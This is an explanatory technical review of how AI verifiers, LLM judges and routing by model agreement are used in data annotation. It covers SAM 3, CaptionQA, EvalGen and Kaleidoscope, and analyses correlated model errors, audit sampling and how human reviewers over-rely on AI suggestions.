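The proposals made annotation 40% slower, but people annotated 9% more objects. Each additional object took about an hour of extra work, compared with about 15 minutes per object for people who started from scratch. That may still be worthwhile if the additional objects are ones people tend to overlook. Carion and colleagues think the proposals drew attention to places where objects might be, and that checking and correcting the proposals took the extra time.

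A higher count does not necessarily mean that people outlined more of the real objects, because any wrong proposals they left in place would also raise it. Comparing both sets of outlines with a carefully reviewed reference would show how many of the additional objects were real.

### Do the verifiers inherit human errors?

A verifier that learns to predict human verdicts will also learn people's common mistakes. Suppose annotators often overlook sheep half hidden behind a fence and call the outlines complete without them. These mistakes should largely cancel out in training if different people overlook different sheep and most people notice any given one. But if most people overlook the half-hidden sheep, the verifier will learn to accept outlines that leave them out.

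Once the AI verifier takes over, the mistake is harder to discover. The picture passes the completeness check and enters the dataset with the hidden sheep unmarked, which trains the next version of SAM 3 to leave such sheep out. The correction step receives only pictures that failed the check, so new corrections can teach the verifier only about omissions like those it already catches. An audit sample could reveal the omissions it misses, but only if people looked more carefully than the original annotators did.

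The researchers' food and drink experiment gives some indirect evidence on this risk. They kept the subject out of the training of both SAM 3 and the verifiers, then produced three versions of new training data for it:

- SAM 3's proposed outlines without any checks
- the same outlines after AI verifiers had checked them
- the same outlines after people had checked them and corrected the incomplete ones

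The researchers then trained SAM 3 on increasing amounts of each version of the data, mixed in equal parts with high-quality data on other subjects. The unchecked outlines helped a little. The AI-checked data helped much more, and with enough of it, the model performed about as well as with the human-checked data. It eventually did better than the combination of SAM 3 and AI verifiers that had produced the labels. So a model doesn't necessarily reproduce every error in its training data, at least when it also trains on good data.

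Without the data on other subjects, all three versions gave worse results, and the human version had a clearer lead over the AI-checked one. Carion and colleagues attribute this lead mainly to missing objects, because the AI verifiers could report that an outline was missing but nobody added it. People also made repairs, so the comparison covers more than the quality of the verdicts. The AI-checked data still caught up without such repairs, which is a good result for the AI verifiers.

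But the experiment can't rule out inherited errors, because human annotations were also the standard in the test. Three people outlined the test objects from scratch without seeing SAM 3's proposals, which keeps the model's own errors out of the reference but not errors that people share. If annotators also overlooked half-hidden sheep in the test pictures, a model would lose no points for leaving them out. The experiment shows that AI verdicts can be about as useful as human ones for teaching a model to do what annotators do, but it provides no evidence on how often the annotators were wrong.

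A broader comparison shows more clearly what people contributed. A smaller version of SAM 3 scored 23.7 after training on existing public datasets. Adding data that only models had produced and checked raised the score to 32.8. Adding the main dataset instead, in which people had corrected the failures, raised it to 45.5, and adding both raised it to 47.4. AI verifiers also did many of the checks in the main dataset, so these scores don't compare human verdicts with AI verdicts.

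Much of the difference also came from the subjects the data covered. The model-only data came from web images with ordinary captions. On similar test phrases, models trained on it scored about 6 points lower than those trained on the main dataset, but on specialised food and drink terms, the gap was about 23 points. Meta used the model-only data early in training SAM 3's image skills and dropped it for the final stage, which kept only the highest-quality data.

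## Sending only doubtful items to people: CaptionQA

SAM 3's loop sends people the pictures in which a verifier finds something missing. Another method is to have two models answer the same question separately and bring in a person only if their answers differ. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such a rule to check 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images.

The questions test whether a caption can replace its image. A language model answers them from the caption alone, and the caption scores well if the answers are right. The images are everyday photographs, documents, product pages and scenes that a robot might face. Each image has about 50 questions, so having people check every stored answer would take a lot of work.

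### The routing rule

Three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini) wrote the questions and the stored answers. After automatic filters had removed duplicates and questions that a model could answer without the image, the check worked as follows:

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each see the image, the question and the answer options, and choose one.
2. Four extra options let them object to the question. It may be ambiguous, impossible to answer from the image or unsuitable for testing captions, or none of the answers may be right.
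3. If both models choose the stored answer, the question enters the test set and nobody reads it.
4. In all other cases, a person looks at the image and the question, then corrects, rephrases or discards it.

In an invented example, a picture shows five mugs on a shelf, one half hidden behind a jug, and the stored answer to "How many mugs are on the shelf?" is "four". If GPT-5 answers "four" and Gemini answers "five", a person looks at the picture and corrects the stored answer. If both models answer "four", the wrong answer becomes part of the test.

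Yang and colleagues report that the rule cut the number of questions people had to review by more than 90%. They also sampled 50 questions for each kind of image before and after this stage and measured how many were right.

| Kind of image | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 86% | 97% |
| Documents | 88% | 99% |
| Product pages | 88% | 100% |
| Robot scenes | 86% | 95% |

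If the samples are representative, about 850 of the 33,027 questions are still wrong. But the samples are small, and three of the later figures can't come from 50 questions marked right or wrong, since each question would count for two percentage points. The researchers may have given half marks or averaged two reviewers' scores.

The figures for accuracy and for the reduction in human checking also don't quite match. About 13% of questions were wrong at the start, but fewer than 10% went to people. Even if every question people checked had been wrong, about 3% of all questions would have remained wrong, slightly more than the samples show. Chance could explain the difference, but nearly all of the models' objections would still have to be right.

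People also spent little time on each question. For a new subject with about 10,000 questions, Yang and colleagues estimate three to five hours of manual checking and $40 to $60 in fees for the commercial models. If people check 1,000 of those questions, they have 11 to 18 seconds for each.

GPT-5 checks some questions it wrote itself, and Jin and colleagues found that a model usually repeats its own mistake when it answers again. Gemini is the only model here not made by OpenAI, so it provides much of the protection against repeated mistakes.

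The rule also favours the two checking models when they take the finished test. GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly when it could see the images, but most of the questions are in the test because GPT-5 had already chosen the stored answer. If both checkers overlooked the fifth mug, they get a point for "four", and a better model that counts five is marked wrong.

### When both models make the same mistake

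Agreement between two models is strong evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose that two models give yes-or-no verdicts on captions and that each is wrong with probability ε. The probability that both are wrong about the same caption is

*P*(both wrong) = ε² + ρε(1 − ε)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same captions. In the invented example below, two models judge 10,000 captions and each gets 800 wrong. People see only the captions on which the models disagree.

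| Correlation between errors | Both wrong, so nobody looks | One wrong, so a person looks | Errors among unread verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1,472 | 0.8% |
| 0.21 | 219 | 1,162 | 2.5% |
| 0.56 | 476 | 648 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 8.0% |

As the models' errors become more correlated, more errors get through and people have fewer items to check. A large reduction in human work can therefore mean either that the models are usually both right or that they often make the same mistakes.

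The two middle values are real measurements. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two written answers and compared their choices with reference labels. Five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

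Part of that correlation may come from the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every model that chooses the better answer is marked wrong, and the models appear to share an error. If 4% of the labels were wrong, the same kind of calculation as above gives a correlation of about 0.43 for two models with a measured accuracy of 92%, even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the result for the open models. But those models were wrong on over a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels matter much less for them.

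Other studies also find substantial correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they all agreed. Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

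Kohli and Hossain and colleagues both convert the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the three frontier models to about 1.4. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. These figures measure how much independent information the votes contain and don't directly predict how often the majority is right.

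Choosing models from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models, where the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

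Frontier models share few errors with the small open models (a correlation of 0.07), but a small model still isn't a good partner because the two disagree too often. If a frontier model that is wrong 8% of the time is paired with a small model that is wrong 34% of the time, both err on about 360 of 10,000 captions, compared with 476 for the two frontier models. But they disagree on almost 3,500, and people have to read all of those.

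Multiple-choice questions offer some extra protection, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice general knowledge questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. This happened more often with more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

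CaptionQA's rule is stricter than these figures suggest, because both checkers have to match the stored answer as well as each other. But all three models can easily miss a half-hidden mug. The models' confidence may not reveal such mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the sample was only 46 science questions.

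### Showing people two conflicting answers

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used agreement between models to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Each entry gives a doctor's name, year of diploma, address and consulting hours. Two models read the scanned page, and the system accepts any field on which they agree. If they disagree, a person sees the scan and both readings side by side, with the differing characters highlighted.

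Unlike a single pre-annotation, two conflicting readings show that at least one is wrong, so the person has a reason to look at the scan. Yi expects this to reduce over-reliance, which seems plausible, but the study doesn't compare the two ways of presenting the task.

A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles the differences between the two results. Yi paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen3-VL, and Llama 4 Maverick with Grok 4. On a test page with about 380 fields, people settled 70 fields for one pair and 100 for the other, and the final reviewer settled 16. The word error rate was 4.4% to 14.1% for the single models and 0.3% after the final review.

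That makes 186 human decisions for 380 fields, so the saving is much smaller than CaptionQA's. The second round does catch human mistakes, which CaptionQA's rule can't do. For example, one person had accidentally left a whole entry blank.

Yi assumes that the models' errors are independent, so the chance of a shared error is at most the product of their error rates. For Claude and Qwen, this is 0.087 × 0.044, or fewer than 1 in 250 fields. The chance that an error gets past both pairs would be about 1 in 27,000, so a page of 380 fields should almost never contain one, but the test page contained two.

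One was the name "Douvillé", whose accent had faded to a dot. Llama and Grok both read "Douville", so the system accepted it. In the other half of the process, the person had left this entry blank. The final reviewer chose "Douville" over the blank without noticing the accent.

In the other case, Yi's reference transcription has "Taibout", with a hyphen where the line breaks. Claude and Qwen both read "Taitbout", and the system accepted it. Llama also read "Taitbout" but Grok read "Taihout", so a person had to decide, and chose "Taitbout". The automatic check and the person had then settled on the same wrong reading. Paris has a rue Taitbout, so the models may have supplied a name from their training data. People shown two answers may also assume that one of them is right, and here neither was.

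Yi then applied the method to a larger set with 13,595 fields, and each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of them. Agreement had been 75% to 80% before Yi dropped 150 of the 210 columns of text, partly because the models had agreed too little on them.

To check the accepted fields, a person reviewed one from each of the 60 remaining columns and found no errors. A sample of 60 is too small to confirm an error rate of 1 in 250, because even if 5% of the accepted fields were wrong, it would contain no errors about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 250 with the same confidence would take about 750 fields without an error.

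### What a label costs

Whether a larger audit is affordable depends on the price of human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared the prices of human and model labels for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Both people and models judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

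Neither figure includes the $6.14 spent earlier on having another model pick out the comments about immigration, or the work of writing and testing the guidelines, which people and models shared. That work affected the results, because GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the comments as hostile when asked a single general question and 21.8% when asked the two separate ones.

The largest omission is the cost of checking the model's labels. The $416 includes the cost of 1,200 comments that several people labelled so that the researchers could test the results. Judging by the hours paid, these comments cost about $250. A project that used GPT-5.2's labels but collected its own human test set would therefore pay about $284 in total, about a third less than $416.

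Hakimi and colleagues used the labels to train small classifiers, which can classify new comments with little compute. They trained four models on each set of labels and used macro-F1 to score their predictions against the majority verdicts on the human test set.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
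| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, whether they came from people or a model made a clear difference only for ModernGBERT. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on the larger set of model labels than on the human labels. This is surprising, since people confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled as hostile. But the human training labels were also noisy. Only one person had judged each training comment, typically in about ten seconds, and agreement was modest on comments that several people had judged (an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49).

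Classifiers trained on the cheaper model labels were more often confident when they were wrong. Confidence was above 90% for 2% to 14% of errors by classifiers trained on human labels, 11% to 30% with the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels, and 21% to 39% with labels from the open model Qwen3.5. If people review only the comments on which the classifier is unsure, they will see fewer of its errors. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to the model labels, but these classifiers also had more than six times as much training data, which may have made them more confident.

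### Correcting the pass rate with an audit sample

An audit can also correct a model's overall results. Suppose a project needs to know what share of its captions are correct. It could have people check a random sample and ignore the model's verdicts, but then the cheap verdicts on all the other captions go to waste. Using the model's pass rate alone would carry over any bias in its verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. For a pass rate, the estimate is

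estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

Here *f* is the model's verdict and *h* is the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first term is the model's pass rate on all *N* items. The second term is the average difference between the human and model verdicts on the *n* audited items.

In an invented example, a model passes 92% of 10,000 captions, and people check a random 200. They change 12 of the verdicts (6%) from pass to fail and 2 (1%) from fail to pass. These changes lower the sample's pass rate by 5 percentage points, so the estimated pass rate for all 10,000 captions is 92% minus 5 points, or 87%.

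The estimate is also more precise than one from the human labels alone. The difference is −1 for 6% of the audited captions, +1 for 1% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.07 − 0.05², or 0.0675. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and the uncertainty in the model's pass rate raises it to 1.9. With the 200 human labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.87 × 0.13 / 200), or 2.4 points, and reducing it to 1.9 would take about 330 labels.

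At the TikTok study's prices, the extra 130 labels would cost about $11, so the method is more useful when each label needs an expert or a long look at an image. According to Kohli, a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues shows that no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

A poor verifier can make the estimate worse. If the pass rates stayed the same but people overturned more than about 12% of the verdicts, the differences would vary more than the human labels, and ignoring the model would be better. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the formula that avoids this problem by multiplying the model's verdicts by a weight λ in both terms. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate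 has no systematic bias relative to the human verdicts, even if the model does. In the example, the best weight is about 0.8, but it lowers the standard error only slightly, to 1.8 points.

The captions that routing sends to people can't serve as the audit sample, because people will overturn the model's verdicts on them far more often than on the rest. Routing can still make the audit more efficient. If people already check all 800 captions that the model failed, only the 9,200 that it passed remain uncertain, so all 200 audit checks can go to those. At the same error rates, this lowers the standard error to 1.6 points.

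The correction applies only to the total. Of the 9,200 passed captions, about 600 would be wrong, and the audit would find about 13 of them. The others would stay in the collection unless people checked more captions.

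## Adjusting an automated judge to human grades: EvalGen and Kaleidoscope

An audit sample can correct a verifier's overall pass rate, but the verifier goes on making the same errors. People can also use their grades to choose a better verifier. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool for this called EvalGen, meant for people who develop applications with language models. It works in five steps:

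1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that produced the outputs and suggests criteria, such as "contains no personal information". The user edits or deletes them and adds others.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. A check is either a short program or a prompt that has a language model answer "true" or "false".
3. EvalGen runs the candidates on the outputs. In the meantime, the user grades some of the outputs "good" or "bad".
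4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, as long as it doesn't fail too many good outputs.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades. The user can then start again with different criteria.

### How EvalGen scores the checks

An output fails if any of the chosen checks fails it. EvalGen calculates two rates from the user's grades:

coverage = (bad outputs that fail) / (all bad outputs)

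false failure rate (FFR) = (good outputs that fail) / (all good outputs)

Coverage is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, and the FFR is the false rejection rate. The alignment score combines them:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

This average (the harmonic mean) is low if either part is low. A check that passes everything has a perfect FFR but scores 0, and one that fails outputs at random would be expected to score at most 50%.

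Shankar and colleagues tried EvalGen on two tasks, with 16 graded outputs for each. They compared it with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human input. They graded all the outputs themselves to score both systems.

| Task and system | Checks | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Medical notes, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
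| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% | 66% |
| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% | 54% |

EvalGen did better on one task and equally well on the other, with fewer checks. The researchers had chosen EvalGen's criteria, which probably helped the checks match their grades. The absolute results are weak, since the medical checks missed 18 of 27 bad outputs and the product checks rejected about 20 of 51 good ones.

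The report card is likely to look better than this, because it relies on the same grades used to select the checks. Suppose four candidate checks each catch half of all bad outputs, and the user has graded four outputs as bad. If the candidates' errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one catches all four and appears to have perfect coverage.

A "bad" grade also doesn't show which criterion the output failed, so a flawless check for personal information loses points whenever it passes an output that is bad for another reason. Four of the nine people who later tried EvalGen wanted to see or give grades for each criterion separately. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how AI models behave under pressure, a model judge's overall scores correlated well with human scores (0.84). But the judge and the human majority hardly agreed on which faults were present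 (an F1 score of 0.11 out of 1).

### People changed their criteria while grading

The nine people in the user study had all built language-model applications for companies or products. Shankar and colleagues recruited them through a Twitter post and gave them 100 outputs from GPT-3.5. For each output, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks while thinking aloud. Seven began with the criteria, and two graded five to ten outputs first.

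Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by GPT-4's suggested criteria, but the group disagreed about whether the final checks matched their grades. Their answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

One reason for the low ratings was that participants were still unsure of their criteria. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two had a rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues use the term *criteria drift* for this process, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

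Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but for a tweet with "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. Both got a check that looked for the hash sign, which matched only the second person's grades. The written criterion didn't specify which of the two was meant, so better code would not have helped.

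A study of nine people in one short session can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, also observed it with twelve practitioners and four other tasks, including sorting patients by urgency and screening job applicants. The two research teams overlap, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep coming. Their study was too short to test this. People can also change their opinion of a single output. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated chatbot answers, then rated them again about two days later. Some changed their ratings because they had tried the advice in the meantime, for example by running the code or cooking the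 recipe.

### Why fixed labels are a problem, and what re-grading fixes

Scoring a judge against a fixed set of human labels assumes that people applied the same standard to every output. If they changed their criteria halfway through, a judge that follows the final criteria perfectly loses points on the early labels, and a judge that scores well on all the labels may follow neither the old criteria nor the new ones.

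The obvious remedy is to re-grade the early outputs, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme partway through grading exams. Several participants changed earlier grades in EvalGen. One instead twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

In an invented example, a user grades four captions that each describe "a crowd", in the order shown. One candidate check accepts "a crowd" if the image shows at least five people, and the other requires at least ten.

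| People in the image | First grade | Check: at least 5 | Check: at least 10 | Grade after re-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | good | pass | fail | bad |
| 40 | good | pass | pass | good |
| 6 | bad | pass | fail | bad |
| 3 | bad | fail | fail | bad |

The user at first accepts five people as a crowd but, after seeing a real crowd of 40, decides that six are too few. No minimum number of people fits both grades. The first check has 50% coverage and an FFR of 0, while the second has 100% coverage and an FFR of 50%. Both have an alignment of 67%, so the grades don't show which check is better. Once the user changes the first grade to "bad", the first check's alignment drops to 50% and the second's rises to 100%.

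Another user might instead resolve the conflict by accepting six people as a crowd, and the first check would then score 100%. Re-grading makes one person's labels consistent, but it can't establish whether "a crowd" matches an image of five people. That depends on what the captions are for, and a project with several reviewers would need a written rule.

Re-grading also doesn't show whether the new standard is better. The participants who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do. Re-grading also adds work each time the criteria change. It takes less work to detect a change in standards by having people grade a few of the same items in every round. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) does this with ratings of research ideas, subtracting each person's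 change on the repeated ideas from their later ratings of new ones.

Sometimes both answers are reasonable, and requiring people to pick one hides this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that agreed most with a single label per comment performed 34% worse than the best judge once they accounted for ambiguity. They suggest letting people mark every label they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. Asked whether five people are "a crowd", many reviewers would probably choose "maybe".

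Writing down how people already judge outputs can help more than collecting more grades. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a project on AI moderators for group discussions, 20 people judged 50 decisions about whether and how to step in. A model judge's agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.29. People were first considering the state of the conversation, which the judge's instructions didn't mention. Rewriting the instructions raised kappa to 0.70. The rewrite seems to have drawn on the same 50 decisions, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

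### Kaleidoscope: the loop in practice

In *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Teams there use Kaleidoscope to test chatbots, such as one that answers staff questions about expense claims. It generates test questions, collects the chatbot's answers, and sets up three candidate judges for each criterion, normally based on different models.

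To check accuracy, Kaleidoscope splits each answer into claims and drops those not worth checking, such as headings. A first-pass judge marks the remaining claims as supported or unsupported by the chatbot's source documents. If one claim is unsupported, the whole answer counts as inaccurate, the same rule that applies to captions.

A person then reviews a sample of the answers, 20% by default, with the first-pass judge's labels and highlighted claims on screen. To reduce over-reliance on the judge, Tan and colleagues make reviewers select a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the judge's.

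They didn't test whether it does. Their three-week pilot had eight users and no comparison group, and their other experiments measured the judges, not the reviewers. The difference may also be small in practice. According to *Scoring and Validation*, a page of GovTech's documentation for the tool, the judge's recommendation is already filled in and reviewers "only need to confirm or override it".

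Over-reliance would put errors into the reviewers' labels and also make the judge look more reliable than it is, because the judge is measured against those labels. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of answers and reviewers go along with half of those errors. The judge then agrees with 85% of the labels, although it is right only 70% of the time. It also gains an advantage over the other two candidates, whose labels the reviewers didn't see by default. Having reviewers label some answers before they see any suggestion would avoid this.

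#### Measured agreement

To develop the judges, two people labelled 108 question-and-answer pairs from four chatbots on 14 criteria. Tan and colleagues scored each judge against each person separately and averaged the results. These are the highest kappas they report for eight of the criteria:

| Criterion | Best judge's agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Bias | 0.82 |
| Clarity | 0.65 |
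| Empathy | 0.56 |
| Structure | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.38 |
| Specificity | 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.17 |

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 108 pairs to pick the best of several models and prompts. For specificity, the criterion may be more of a problem than the judge, since the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.32. Their agreement on structure was 0.67, so the judge had more room to improve there.

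The Kaleidoscope experiments left out the accuracy criteria, which the system checks claim by claim in a separate process. That process is the part of Kaleidoscope most like checking a caption, but we don't know how well it agrees with people.

### How much agreement is enough?

Kaleidoscope uses a judge only if its macro-F1 against the human labels is above 0.5. The judges that pass decide by majority vote, and if none pass, Kaleidoscope withholds the automated score. Teams can change the threshold, and Tan and colleagues describe it as a local quality check, not proof that a judge is correct.

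Even so, 0.5 is very low for a criterion with two labels. It excludes a judge that gives every answer the same label, but if the labels are evenly split, a judge that guesses at random will score about 0.5. GovTech recommends labelling 10 to 20 answers out of 50. With ten labels, five of each kind, a guessing judge passes if it gets at least six right, which happens 38% of the time. If all three candidates guess independently, at least one passes about 76% of the time. More labels wouldn't solve this, because the threshold is at the level of chance.

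A judge can also pass comfortably while making many errors. The best verbosity judge had a kappa of 0.38, but its published results imply a macro-F1 of about 0.68. They also imply that it labeled roughly half of the acceptable answers too wordy. If people review the flagged answers, a limit on the false rejection rate, like EvalGen's, would catch this problem.

Whatever the threshold, a judge that scores close to it may pass on one run and fail on the next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) revised a judge's prompt about 50 times, and the judge's kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so the team ignored small changes.

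A project can require the judge to do about as well as a person instead of setting a fixed threshold. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the judge with each human annotator and accepts it if it wins against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and tests whether agreement within the panel gets meaningfully worse. The test often needs only about 100 items.

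This kind of test is fairer on a criterion such as specificity, where people disagree. But it needs labels from several people, and Kaleidoscope's pilot had only about 40 reviewed answers across four chatbots, with one to three users for each. It also relies on the existing labels, so if the annotators have since changed their minds about what counts as a crowd, a judge that reproduces their old standard would still pass.

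## How well people correct AI suggestions: an experiment with 2,784 annotators

Kaleidoscope's reviewers see a judge's label before they choose their own, and the pilot didn't measure how often they accept a wrong label. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured this for a simpler kind of suggestion, a number taken from a table. They also varied the review conditions to find out which ones make people miss errors.

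### The task

The participants were crowdworkers in the United States. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with suggestions such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and had to mark each suggestion as correct or incorrect. In this example, 533 was correct, and 869, the figure for 2019, would have been incorrect. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products.

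No AI was involved. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in the same task. Experts had already established the right values. Three conditions varied at random:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The other half only had to reject it.
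- Half were offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then judged the same seven tables, with four wrong suggestions and three right ones. The results include only these seven tables. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a missed error, or false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is a needless correction, or false rejection.

Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. That is not much better than rejecting everything, which would have been right for four of the seven, or 57%. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error:

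| Suggestion | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: misspelled or invented number | 82% |
| Wrong: number from another year or scope | about 77% |
| Wrong: number breaks one of the task's rules | 31% |
| Right, but hard to recognise as right (BlackBerry's table) | 21% |

The rules stayed on the screen throughout, including one that required a figure for the whole company. For BlackBerry's table, annotators also had to know about two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions, which crowdworkers could hardly be expected to know.

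If the four wrong suggestions included one error of each kind (counting year and scope separately), these figures imply that people missed about a third of the errors and rejected about a third of the right suggestions. Most of the needless corrections would have been on BlackBerry's table. On the other two right suggestions, people would have been correct about 90% of the time.

### What requiring a correction changed

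People who had to enter the correct value rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (*p* = 0.028). In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time spent, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

The abstract mentions the missed errors but not the needless corrections, and so does the abstract of the version that Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. It's easy to come away thinking that the requirement made people worse at the task, which it didn't. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, the two effects combine as follows:

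change in accuracy = −(4 × change in missed errors + 3 × change in needless corrections) / 7

For example, if the share of missed errors rose by 2 percentage points, the share of needless corrections must have fallen by about 7 points for accuracy to rise by 2 points. The whole gain in accuracy amounts to one more correct judgment for every seven people.

These effects are small, but they matter more if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose people review 1,000 captions, of which 100 are wrong. When they only have to reject a caption, they miss 30 of the wrong ones and reject 90 of the right ones. When they also have to rewrite it, they miss 35 and reject 45. They make 40 fewer mistakes in total when they have to rewrite, but they leave five more wrong captions in the collection. A needless rewrite of a caption may only waste time, because an image has many correct captions,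 but a needless correction to a number in a table makes it wrong.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The effect makes sense for someone who wants to be right but also wants to save effort. Suppose a correct judgment is worth *b* to a reviewer, and entering a correction costs them *c*. If they think the suggestion is wrong with probability *p*, then rejecting it is worth *pb* − *c* and accepting it is worth (1 − *p*)*b*. They will reject it if

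*p* > 1/2 + *c* / (2*b*)

If rejecting a suggestion takes no extra effort, reviewers reject any that is more likely wrong than right. If the effort of correcting it equals a fifth of the value of a correct judgment, they need to be 60% sure it is wrong before they reject it, and if the effort equals the full value, they accept everything. So when the screen makes rejecting more work than accepting, reviewers approve some suggestions they suspect are wrong because they aren't sure enough to do the extra work.

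Survey researchers know well that respondents learn to say "no" when a "yes" leads to follow-up questions. Beck and colleagues based their prediction on such findings.

But saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because if people judged the probabilities well, a higher threshold would have made them less accurate. They may have been too ready to reject suggestions in the first place, as with BlackBerry's table. Or looking for the correct value may have made them check again. Someone who suspects that 533 is wrong, and then finds no better number in the table, may realise that it was right. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

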